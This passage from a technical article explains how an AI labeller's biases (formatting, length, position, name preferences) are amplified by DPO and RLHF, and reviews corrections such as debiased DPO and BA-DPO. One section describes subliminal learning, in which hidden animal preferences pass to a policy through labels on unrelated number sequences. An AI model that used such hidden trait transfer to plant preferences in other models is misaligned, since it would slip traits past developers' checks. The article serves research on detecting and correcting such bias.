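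Take a feature that appears in 30% of the reference policy's responses, so that its odds are 0.43, and a bonus of 0.5:

| Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by | Responses with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

At β = 1 the odds rise by a factor of 1.65, which matches the labeller's own odds of choosing the feature when all else is equal (0.62 to 0.38), so the policy inherits the bias at its original strength. Lower values of β amplify the bias, and Lee and colleagues used about 0.05. Stronger biases need less amplification to dominate the policy's output. A labeller that picks Markdown 88% of the time, roughly Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in Soumik's test, gives it a bonus of about 2, which would raise its frequency from 30% to 96% even at β = 0.5.

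A weak penalty (a low β) amplifies differences in quality as much as it amplifies the labeller's bias. A plain answer that is better than a formatted one by more than $c$ still scores higher, and the policy chooses it almost every time. The bias does harm when the plain answer is better by less than $c$, because the formatted answer then scores slightly higher and a low β makes the policy almost always choose it.

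Length works a little differently, because a response can always be longer. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's responses are roughly normally distributed with variance $s^2$, and each extra token adds $k$ to the score. The ideal policy's responses are then $k s^2/\beta$ tokens longer on average than the reference policy's. If the labeller picks the longer response 62% of the time when two responses differ by 100 tokens, $k$ is 0.005. If $s$ is 40 tokens, the average response grows by 16 tokens at β = 0.5 and by 80 at β = 0.1.

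These figures rest on assumptions that real training meets only roughly. The labeller's choices have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the bonus has to be the same for every response, whereas Soumik found that the preference for Markdown was much weaker on creative writing. Training also has to reach the ideal policy, but developers usually stop well short of it. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, rescale the rewards. GRPO usually divides each group's scores by their spread, so the bonus's effect depends on its size relative to the other differences within the group. The formula is therefore more useful for finding the direction of a bias's effect, and what strengthens it, than for predicting an exact percentage.

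To use the formula, we also need to know which part of the score is bias. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that we can't determine this from preference labels alone. If all the labellers favour a feature equally, the labels are the same whether the feature has real value or the labellers share a bias. Data from a single AI labeller always have this problem.

### Why random errors do less damage

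Label noise has a different effect. Suppose the labeller would pick response A with probability $p$, and someone then flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. The labels now favour A with probability

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

If $p$ is 80% and a fifth of the labels are flipped, $p'$ is 68%. Every preference's distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor, but none crosses 50% as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The better response wins more than half the time, so the reward model still learns the right ranking, with smaller gaps between the scores.

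A systematic bias can reverse the ranking of two answers. If a plain answer is better than a formatted one by 0.3, but the labeller gives formatting a bonus of 0.5, the labeller scores the formatted answer 0.2 higher and prefers it 55% of the time.

Collecting more preference pairs can compensate for random labelling errors, but not for a labeller's bias. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many pairs to measure a slight preference as precisely as with error-free labels ($1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction flipped). If the labeller is biased, extra pairs only measure the biased preference more precisely.

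Position bias looks systematic, since a labeller may favour the first slot on thousands of pairs in a row. But it acts like noise once the developer averages over both orders. Let $\Delta$ be response A's lead in quality and $s$ the bonus that the labeller gives to whichever response comes first. The averaged label for A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\Delta + s) + \sigma(\Delta - s)\big]$$

If the responses are equally good, the average over the two orders is exactly 0.5, however large $s$ is. If A leads by 0.5 and the first slot is worth 2, the labeller gives A 92% in one order and 18% in the other. The average is 55%, compared with 62% for a labeller without position bias. The average still favours A, and the effect is the same as flipping about 28% of the unbiased labeller's labels at random.

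Averaging over the two orders does not remove length bias, because the longer response gets its bonus in both. If the responses are equal in quality and the bonus is 0.5, the longer one gets a preference of 62% in either order.

A developer who asks the labeller about each pair only once can turn position bias into noise by randomising the order of the two responses. If the program always puts the policy's response first and another model's second, a labeller biased towards the first position will systematically favour the policy's writing.

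### Only differences between responses carry a bias

The reward model learns from the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. If both responses use Markdown, or neither does, the labeller's bonus for Markdown cancels out and the pair contains no information about it. Similarly, a labeller biased towards emojis can't teach the policy to use them through pairs without emojis.

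A labeller's bias toward a feature can affect a preference label only when one response has the feature and the other doesn't. If a feature appears in 30% of the policy's responses and both responses in a pair are sampled independently, 42% of pairs differ on it ($2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$). If it appears in 1% of responses, only 2% of pairs do, so a bias toward something the policy seldom writes has little effect on the labels. Responses from other models can contain features that the policy rarely produces, so the labeller's biases have more chances to affect the labels when a dataset includes responses from many models.

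The process slows once most responses have the feature, because fewer and fewer new pairs differ on it. When 98% of responses have it, only 4% of new pairs differ. A bias toward length does not slow in this way, because two sampled responses almost always differ in length.

### Experiments that change the labels

The most direct test of how a labeller's bias enters the trained model is to change only the labeller's preferences. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step, the current policy (PaLM 2 Extra-Small) generated two responses, the labeller (PaLM 2 Large) chose the better one, and they updated the policy on that choice. In separate runs on helpful dialogue, they prompted the labeller to prefer responses that were "helpful", "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short".

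| Labeller's instruction | Average response | Quality score from people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |

The policy never saw these instructions, so the labeller's choices alone caused the change in length. Quality fell along with length, although even the shortest responses scored slightly above the starting model's 3.19. Some of that fall may reflect the raters' own preference for longer answers. The models are obsolete, and an explicit instruction probably affects labels more than an unintended bias would, but the experiment is strong evidence that a policy can learn a preference about length from its labels.

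A preference for length that the prompt did not request also appeared in the same study. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained this way wrote significantly longer summaries than one trained through a reward model, although PaLM 2 Large was the labeller for both. The training procedure therefore affects how much a given labeller lengthens the policy's output. Raters still preferred the first policy's summaries when they compared summaries of similar length, so it had also gained in quality.

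Ferrara and colleagues measured bias amplification using a bias of known size. They signed every response in UltraFeedback with a first name that signals a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, built to prefer names associated with women and with Black people, then labelled the pairs. The reference policy signed with each group of names about equally often.

On pairs that differed only in the name, the simulated annotators chose the name associated with Black people 67% of the time. If the policy had picked up this preference without amplifying it, it would have used such names in about 68% of its signatures. After DPO, policies with half a billion and 8 billion parameters both used them 99% of the time. The share of names associated with women rose to between 96% and 97%. This amplification is probably close to the worst case, because a signature has no effect on the rest of the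 answer and is therefore about the easiest feature for a policy to change.

Labels from real annotators had a similar effect on length. Ferrara and colleagues trained the same two models on MultiPref, and DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens in the smaller model and from 310 to 378 in the larger. Some of the extra length may be useful, since people sometimes prefer a longer answer because it is better. Although these labels came from people, DPO uses AI labels in the same way.

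### How little biased data it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, asked how many biased pairs a reward model needs to learn the bias. They started from UltraFeedback pairs, removed every pair that contained the formatting being tested (lists or bold type), and added a small number of new pairs. The two responses in each new pair were identical except that one had this formatting removed, and the label always favoured the formatted version. They then tested the reward model on 200 held-out pairs of the same kind.

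| Biased pairs added | Prefers lists | Prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

A share of 0.7% means a few hundred pairs among tens of thousands. These few can bias the reward model because the other pairs contain no lists, so the model learns the value of a list almost entirely from the pairs that Zhang and colleagues added. An ordinary dataset would also contain pairs in which the unformatted response is better, and these would counteract the bias. A developer who wants to know whether a bias will enter the trained model should therefore look at the pairs that differ on the feature, not at their share of the whole dataset.

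Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to choose the best and worst of five responses from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and trained that model on those pairs with DPO. Llama already used a lot of bold type and lists, and every trained version used more of both. The type of bias planted in the reward model affected which format increased most.

Training with the reward model that had received no biased pairs also increased formatting, even though that reward model showed almost no preference for lists in the controlled test. Perhaps lists accompany something else it rewarded, such as a more thorough answer. A test with matched pairs can't detect that indirect preference because it holds everything else fixed.

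### Biases that did not carry over

A bias in the labels does not always end up in the policy's writing. Annotators in MultiPref chose the answer with Markdown about 73% of the time when a pair differed in formatting, and chose the longer answer about as often when a pair differed in length. But when Ferrara and colleagues corrected for length, DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62% in the smaller model and from 56% to 57% in the larger. Both changes are within the variation between training runs. At a low β, the odds formula would have predicted Markdown in nearly every answer.

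The discrepancy could be partly due to a correlation between the two features. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so the annotators may often have chosen them for their length. In that case the bonus for Markdown itself was much smaller than one would infer from the 73%, and the policy could get most of the reward by writing longer answers. This is a guess, but it is a good reason not to put raw win rates from natural data into the formula. The bonus has to be measured on pairs that differ only in the feature being studied.

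The policy had nonetheless learned something about formatting. DPO expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so the trained policy can also score responses. This implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices 6.6 percentage points more accurately on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that didn't. A policy can therefore have a bias that hardly shows in its ordinary output but might appear if someone later used the policy to rank responses or trained it further.

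Zephyr provides a second example. GPT-4 supplied the labels for its training data, and when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on matched pairs, it strongly favoured all six features they tried. They then scored the same kinds of pair with Zephyr's implicit reward:

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% | 37.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 26.5% |
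| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 72.0% |
| Links | 87.3% | 58.0% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, …") | 88.8% | 21.0% |

Zephyr shared GPT-4 Turbo's preference for exclamation marks and perhaps for links, but not its other four preferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's labels favour formatting less than overall verdicts do because they come from separate ratings of four aspects. The preferred responses in UltraFeedback are 13% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval's data, where GPT-4 chose the better answer overall. The rarity of some features may also have mattered, since few pairs differ on emojis. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 Turbo is a later version than the model that labelled UltraFeedback, and because the comparison measures how Zephyr ranks responses, not what Zephyr writes.

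### Traits that pass through unrelated text

These biases all concern features that a reader can see in the response, but a model can also pass on a preference through data that contains no reference to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. A model instructed to love a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour the same animal.

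Preference labels might transmit a labeller's bias even if the biased model writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt, and a second copy judged them. They measured how much more probability the judge assigned to each sequence when told to love cats than when given a neutral instruction. The sequence with the largest increase became the winner of a preference pair, and the one with the smallest became the loser. They trained one policy on these pairs and, for comparison, another on the same pairs with winners and losers swapped.

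After DPO, the team asked both policies 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal. The normally trained policy gave the target animal a higher probability than the swapped policy did on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. The labels therefore seem to have transmitted two of the three preferences. The published margins of error cover variation between questions but not variation between training runs, which could well be larger.

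Unlike ordinary labelling, this procedure isolates the judge's trait by subtracting the neutral judge's preference. When the judge instead chose between two sequences, the effect became weak and inconsistent. With a judge biased only by its instructions, the normally trained policy didn't favour cats more than the swapped one on any of the 50 questions. This is a consistent difference in the direction opposite to the judge's bias, although Magistrali and colleagues interpret it as robustness. On most questions, both policies also favoured cats more than a control policy trained on a neutral judge's choices did, so something other than the judge's bias towards cats was probably affecting them.

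In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction and used the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO. Their policies, which had 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the policy's starting model with a preference for one animal, and its score was the probability it assigned to each list. To isolate the effect of that preference, they trained a second policy from the same starting model with a judge that preferred a different animal, then compared the two policies.

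Kim and Choi repeated this for 46 usable combinations of model, animals, type of list and way of biasing the judge. In 17 of them, the policy moved detectably toward its judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi also sampled answers from the policies in twelve combinations. The animals named in those answers changed in only two, which is weak evidence after allowing for twelve tests.

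The reward's role is clearer. In two combinations, Kim and Choi trained both policies on the average of the two judges' scores, which removes only their disagreement. The policies still learned the list format, but the transfer disappeared. Replacing the scores with ranks had no detectable effect on the transfer, so a developer can't rely on coarser labels to block it.

Surface features carried the trait from the judges to the policy. The judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and their animal also affected whether they preferred larger or smaller numbers. These features differ between the sampled lists, as the odds formula requires. The formula doesn't explain why rewarding certain letters also changes a policy's answer to a question about animals. This happens because the same parameters produce both the letters and the answer, so an update that makes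 certain letters more probable can also change the answer.

This indirect route is unreliable. Telling the judge that it *hated* an animal left most of its preferences about number size unchanged, so much of the effect came from the animal's name being in the prompt. Kim and Choi also tried judges told that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, four of twelve policies had moved toward the judge's trait, two had moved away from it, and six showed no clear change. The policies' implied choices between two descriptions of themselves shifted by about one percentage point at most.

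### Related models

Kim and Choi also replaced the judge with a model from another family, and detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations. Nor did they detect any with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, even when these came from the policy's own family. The larger judges had the same animal preferences but expressed them by favouring different lists, which did not push the policy in the same direction. Developers normally use a labeller much larger than the policy, so this kind of hidden transfer looks like a minor risk for them, though the current evidence comes from very small models.

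Preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its own text or a related model's, doesn't require such a close match. It can work through visible habits of style, so the odds formula applies directly, with "resembles the labeller's writing" as the feature. How much of this bias the policy learns depends on who wrote the responses. Nearly every pair differs on this feature if one response comes from the labeller's family and the other from the policy, as in some of the experiments on stronger teachers, but the difference is usually small if the policy wrote both.

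Correcting for formatting may not remove a reward model's preference for models from its own family. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model on Llama 3 and trained it to ignore bold type and lists. It still ranked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above a version of GPT-4, and they suspect it favoured its own family. They did not test that explanation, and the Llama model might have been better on those prompts.

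### Repeated rounds and self-labelling

Many developers repeat preference training. Each time, the latest policy generates the new responses and serves as the new reference policy, so the KL penalty limits the change within each round but not the total. If the labeller stays the same, each round multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{c/\beta}$. In the example with a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.5, the share of responses with the feature rises from 30% to 54%, 76% and 90% over three rounds. Length grows by a similar number of tokens each round.

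Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 prompts each, resetting the reference policy between rounds. After its first 20,000 prompts, the three-round model used bold type and lists about as much as the single-round model did after all 60,000. The later rounds increased both well beyond that level. Fresh responses and a fresh reference policy evidently mattered more than the number of pairs.

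Policies trained with PPO also used more formatting than the single-round version. But PPO started with a penalty weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and a weaker penalty alone would increase the bias. So the experiment can't show how much of PPO's extra bias comes from the algorithm.

Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round with the same judge, which had mixed effects on the hidden animal preferences. When they trained by imitation of the winning sequences, the gap between the normal and swapped policies grew by 42–65%. When they used DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals, by 28–87%, although DPO had produced much larger gaps for cats and lions in the first round. Their abstract mentions only the increase. The first round of DPO may have left less variation in the sequences for the judge to act on, but they did not measure this.

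Bias can compound faster over successive rounds when the policy is also the labeller. Guo and colleagues describe such a "self-rewarding" method, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024. Training alters the model that gives the bonus, so the bonus may change too. Suppose a model that writes more Markdown also starts to score it higher, so that its bonus grows by half each round, from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1.13. At β = 0.5, the share of formatted responses would then rise from 30% to 54%, 84% and 98%. This growth rate is hypothetical, and a model's judgement could instead improve along with its writing.

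A developer can freeze the labeller to let a model label its own responses without this feedback loop. Lee and colleagues did this in their direct-scoring run on helpful dialogue, using a fixed copy of the starting policy as the labeller. Any bias in the copy could still enter the policy, but the copy's bonus could not grow as the policy changed.

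## Ways to correct for a labeller's bias

A developer can correct for a labeller's bias by adjusting the labels, the reward or the training loss. Some methods work only on a bias the developer has already identified. A length penalty, for instance, does not correct a bias towards certain formatting. Other methods use human labels, which can correct biases nobody has identified but cost far more than AI labels.

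### Better prompts

Soumik tested whether better prompts make labellers agree more with people, using 400 human-labelled pairs from MT-Bench. With the plain prompt, the model gives a verdict and a reason. With the most elaborate method, it reasons step by step and scores both responses on five criteria. It does this with the responses in each order, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table shows how often each model matched the human label and how strongly it favoured padded answers (0 is neutral).

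| Labeller | Agreement, plain | Agreement, elaborate | Length score, plain | Length score, elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The gains for Claude and Flash are too large to be chance, even after allowing for the number of comparisons. But the three models that improved most also leaned further toward padded answers. With only 50 padded pairs, any single change in the length score could be chance, but four of the five scores rose. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that a prompt has removed the bias toward padded answers. The bias may even raise agreement if the people who labelled MT-Bench share it.

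Some of the gain for Flash and Llama probably comes from ties. People called 24% of these pairs ties, while both models called only 4% ties with the plain prompt. The elaborate method raised the share to 16% for Flash and 20% for Llama. More ties can improve agreement, but the policy learns little from a tied pair. Claude's improvement looks more useful for training, because its ties fell from 24% to 12% while its agreement rose.

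Step-by-step reasoning alone helped most on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse response has some superficial appeal, where it raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Judging each pair in both orders lowered all five models' accuracy by between 1.5 and 11 points, and Soumik advises against it for such pairs. That advice suits evaluation better than labelling, because LLMBar has no ties and so counts every tied verdict as a mistake, whereas in training a tie only means that the pair goes unused.

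Reasoning also reduced the preference for Markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The elaborate method left both scores above 0.7. At 0.60, Gemini still chose Markdown 80% of the time. By the odds formula, with β at 0.5, a policy's use of Markdown would rise from 30% of its answers to 87%, compared with 96% at the original score of 0.76.

A more direct remedy, which Soumik recommends but did not test, is to strip the formatting from both responses before the labeller sees them. The labeller then can't reward Markdown for its own sake, but it also can't give credit for a table that makes an answer clearer. Stripping the formatting also doesn't remove any preference for length.

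### Panels of labellers

Several models can label each pair together, which costs more but may cancel biases that differ between models. Soumik cites research in which diverse panels judged more reliably, and other research in which adding models amplified some biases.

The earlier bias scores suggest that averaging labels from a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o would cancel much of their length bias but not their style bias. Their length scores are +0.40, −0.12 and −0.04, which average +0.08, so the panel would favour the padded answer 54% of the time. Their style scores are +0.76, +0.68 and +0.10, which average +0.51, so the panel would favour Markdown 76% of the time.

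A majority vote would be worse than an average. If the three models chose Markdown 88%, 84% and 55% of the time and their choices were independent, Markdown would win the vote on 87% of pairs. The two biased models would outvote the nearly neutral one, so a panel should average its members' probabilities. The panel's models should also differ in their measured biases, and choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will.

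### Controls on length and style

A developer who knows the bias can subtract it from the reward. For length, the simplest correction is a charge of $\alpha$ for each token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. In the earlier formula for length, this replaces $k$, the labeller's bonus per token, with $k-\alpha$, so setting $\alpha = k$ cancels the bias. A larger charge makes the policy favour answers shorter than their quality justifies, so the developer first has to measure $k$.

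R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO, and that penalty can easily be too large. When Ferrara and colleagues tried R-DPO on MultiPref with $\alpha$ at 0.005, the smaller model's answers averaged 311 tokens, compared with 385 under ordinary DPO. R-DPO had probably overcorrected, because the policy's implicit reward now predicted the annotators' choices worse on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. With the published setting of 0.02, answers fell to 138 tokens.

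The collapsed answers also used Markdown more often, at a length-adjusted rate of 70% compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. The labels still rewarded formatting, and a policy that can no longer gain from length may gain more from other features. A developer who corrects for one feature should therefore measure the others again.

SamPO, another method for DPO, addresses a different cause of length bias. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long responses can produce large rewards just by having more terms. SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, SamPO's answers were even longer than DPO's, at 421 tokens for the smaller model and 383 for the larger. SamPO doesn't change the labels, so it can't remove a preference for length that they contain.

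Some reward models instead have two outputs, one of which learns to capture length. The developer discards that output before training the policy. This avoids choosing $\alpha$ by hand, but still works only for a feature the developer has identified.

### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require naming the bias. It needs a large set of $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with both an AI label and a human one. The calculation has three steps:

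1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs.
2. On the doubly labelled pairs, compute the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human labels. The average difference estimates how far the AI labels shift the loss.
3. Subtract that difference from the loss in the first step, and train the policy on the result.

In symbols, the corrected loss is

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi;\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_j) - \ell(\pi;z_j)\big]$$

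Here $\ell(\pi;z)$ is the DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with label $z$, where $\hat z$ is an AI label and $z$ is a human label. The first sum runs over the AI-labelled pairs and the second over the doubly labelled ones. The weight $w_j$ equals 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both sets. Otherwise, it is larger for doubly labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. The difference depends on the current policy, so the program recomputes it throughout training.

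The bracket is zero when the two labels agree and $g$ when they disagree, where $g$ is the policy's implicit score for the human's choice minus its score for the other response. Because the loss subtracts $g$, it falls as $g$ rises, so each disagreement pushes the policy toward the human's choice.

Suppose the AI labeller picks the formatted response in 62% of equally good pairs, while people pick it in 50%. The AI's labels train the policy to favour formatting, but the pairs labelled by both the AI and people show the 12-point difference. Subtracting it brings the rate back to 50%, even if nobody has noticed that formatting was the cause. The method doesn't correct the human annotators' own biases, because it treats their labels as correct.

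The term $-g$ has no lower limit, so a flexible policy could keep reducing the loss by pushing the scores apart on a few disputed pairs. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded rewards, but a developer would have to watch for it in practice.

### How many human labels the correction needs

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the corrected policy loses compared with the best possible one:

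$$\text{loss of reward} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and $v$ measures how complex the possible policies are. The last term is the error from estimating the weights, and it disappears when one model wrote all the responses. The constant $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the probabilities that the reference policy gives to responses. For a language model these probabilities are tiny, so the bound is not useful for estimating the actual size of the loss, though its form is still informative.

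Adding AI labels shrinks only the first term, and adding human labels shrinks only the second. Because $\nu$ multiplies the second term, $n$ human labels count as much as $n/\nu$ would without any AI labels. If the labeller disagrees with people on 22% of pairs, 2,000 human labels count as much as about 9,000. The two terms are equal when $n = \nu N$, which for the 92,000 Reddit pairs is about 20,000 human labels. With fewer human labels than that, the second term is larger and further AI labels help little.

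The multiplier is limited because people also disagree with each other. If mistakes are independent, as assumed earlier, even a perfect labeller would disagree with a single annotator about 15% of the time, so one human label could count for at most about seven human labels.

### What the tests of debiased DPO measured

The film-review experiment described earlier tested this correction, with 40% of labels flipped at random and "true" labels from GPT-4o mini for a fifth of the pairs. Xia and colleagues ran the same test on summaries and dialogue with real human labels. In a fourth test, a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, supplied the AI labels, and a much larger Qwen3 model stood in for people. The win rates are against the starting model for film reviews and against reference responses in the other three tests, which used nearly deterministic sampling.

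| Test | Uncorrected DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With randomly flipped labels, the correction closed 77% of the gap on film reviews and about 90% on summaries and dialogue. But random flips are noise, so these tests don't show that it can correct a systematic bias. Since noise mainly shrinks the differences between scores, a lower β might have restored some of the lost performance without any human labels.

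The fourth test is more realistic because a real labeller's mistakes can all be in the same direction. The two Qwen models agreed on only 62% of pairs, and the correction closed 60% of the gap. However, the test would not detect any bias that the two models share, and the larger model also judged the finished policies.

None of the experiments includes a policy trained only on the pairs with true labels, so the results can't show how much the AI labels contributed. The human labels alone might have produced most of the improvement.

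Xia and colleagues also applied their correction to IPO, a method related to DPO. The correction raised the win rate on film reviews from 79.9% to 87.4%. But an uncorrected variant that learned from fixed pairs reached 86.8%, and did slightly better than the corrected method on summaries. The benefit is less clear for IPO than for DPO.

### Correcting without trusted labels

BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues introduce, needs no trusted labels, but the developer has to name the feature and be able to detect it in a response. Each annotator $k$ gets a bonus $\theta_k$ for that feature, and training estimates the bonuses along with the policy. The loss for one labelled pair is

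$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \theta_k\,[f(y_w) - f(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $u$ is the usual DPO score gap between the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, and $f$ is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 otherwise. After training, the developer discards the bonuses and keeps the policy.

The bonus changes how much weight each pair gets in the update. Without it, a pair of responses that the policy scores equally has a weight of 0.50. With a bonus of 1, the weight falls to 0.27 if the annotator picks the response with the feature, because the bonus partly explains that choice, and rises to 0.73 if the annotator picks the other response despite the bias. When the responses are equally good, this annotator picks the one with the feature 73% of the time, so the many small updates towards the feature cancel the few large ones away from it. Pairs that don't differ on the feature have the same effect as in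 ordinary DPO.

Disagreements between annotators show how their biases differ, but not how biased each annotator is. Suppose that, on answers with the same content, annotator A picks the formatted one 73% of the time and annotator B picks it half the time. The bonus A gives formatting must then be 1 point of reward higher than B's. The labels fit two explanations equally well. Formatting may add no value, with A biased toward it by 1 point and B neutral. Or formatting may add 1 point of reward, with A neutral and B biased against it by 1 point.

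Ferrara and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that labels alone can't separate a feature's value from a bias that all the annotators share. Adding any constant $c$ to the feature's true value and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bonus leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The labels can therefore identify the differences between annotators' bonuses, provided that shared pairs link all the annotators, but not the bonuses' common level. Adding more annotators or labelling models doesn't remove the ambiguity.

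Under the odds formula, the common level determines how often the policy uses the feature, so the developer has to choose it. By default, training starts from the reference policy with all bonuses at zero, and in the experiments the shared preference ended up in the bonuses. The policy then uses the feature about as often as the reference policy did. This default treats the whole shared preference as bias and keeps any bias the reference policy already had. A developer can instead set a target, such as using two groups of names equally often.

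### Results for BA-DPO

The table shows the simplest version, which estimates a single bonus for all annotators. The names come from the simulated annotators described earlier, and the lengths come from MultiPref's human annotators.

| Feature and model size | Reference policy | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names, 0.5 billion | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Women's names, 8 billion | 47% | 97% | 49% |
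| Black-associated names, 0.5 billion | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Black-associated names, 8 billion | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Answer length, 0.5 billion | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 341 tokens |
| Answer length, 8 billion | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 344 tokens |

BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift in names, with no loss in quality as measured by a separate reward model. Estimating a bonus for each annotator gave nearly the same policy, even though those estimates closely matched the planted biases (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98). This is encouraging for AI labels, because a developer with one labeller can estimate only a single bonus.

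BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. The rest may remain because some of it is useful detail, or because the experiment counted a response as long only if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and so did not correct smaller differences. Without the correction, the policy's implicit reward predicted annotators' choices 12.6 points more accurately on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 1.9 points for the smaller model, which suggests that it removed most of the learned preference for length.

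A bias that the developer doesn't declare stays in the policy. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two kinds of name bias, the other remained, and the method removed only part of the declared one. They didn't test the method on labels from language models. Their simulated annotators followed the method's assumptions exactly, which real labellers won't do.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the common level from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased. Such annotators may be hard to find, but their judgments would be used to estimate only one number per feature. With 400 pairs that differ only in formatting, for example, the share of judgments that favour the formatted response has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

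### Combining human and AI labels

Mixing human labels with AI labels reduces bias much less than using the human labels to correct the AI labels. If the AI labels favour a feature by 12 points more than human labels do, and a fifth of all labels are human, the mixture still favours it by 9.6 points more.

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and AI labels for summarization. Their policy trained on both kinds of label beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and raters who compared the two policies directly had no clear preference. They tested only one mixture in one experiment, and suggested but did not try using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses.

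Another option is to send people only the pairs where their judgment matters most. *RLTHF* did this and used 6–7% of the usual human effort. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MultiPref, learns whether to send each comparison to people or to a language model.

Routing that relies on the labeller's uncertainty misses pairs on which the labeller is confidently biased, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was when it chose Markdown on every mathematics question. The pairs it does select are unsuitable for debiased DPO, which needs doubly labelled pairs that represent the whole dataset. If people label only the hardest pairs, the measured disagreement will be too high. A developer can avoid both problems by having people label a random sample as well.

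### What the labels cost

AI labels are now so cheap that human labels account for most of the budget. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 per pair for two GPT-4 calls, each with about 830 prompt tokens and 61 reasoning tokens. Soumik puts the elaborate method at about $0.001 per pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, at 2025 prices. The table applies these figures and the 2023 price of $0.67 for a human label to the 92,000 Reddit pairs. Actual costs would differ, partly because MT-Bench responses are longer than Reddit summaries.

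| Labels | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| People only | $62,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | $1,400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | $90 |
| Flash, plus 2,000 human labels for debiased DPO | $1,400 |
| Flash, plus human corrections on 6–7% of pairs | $3,800–4,400 |

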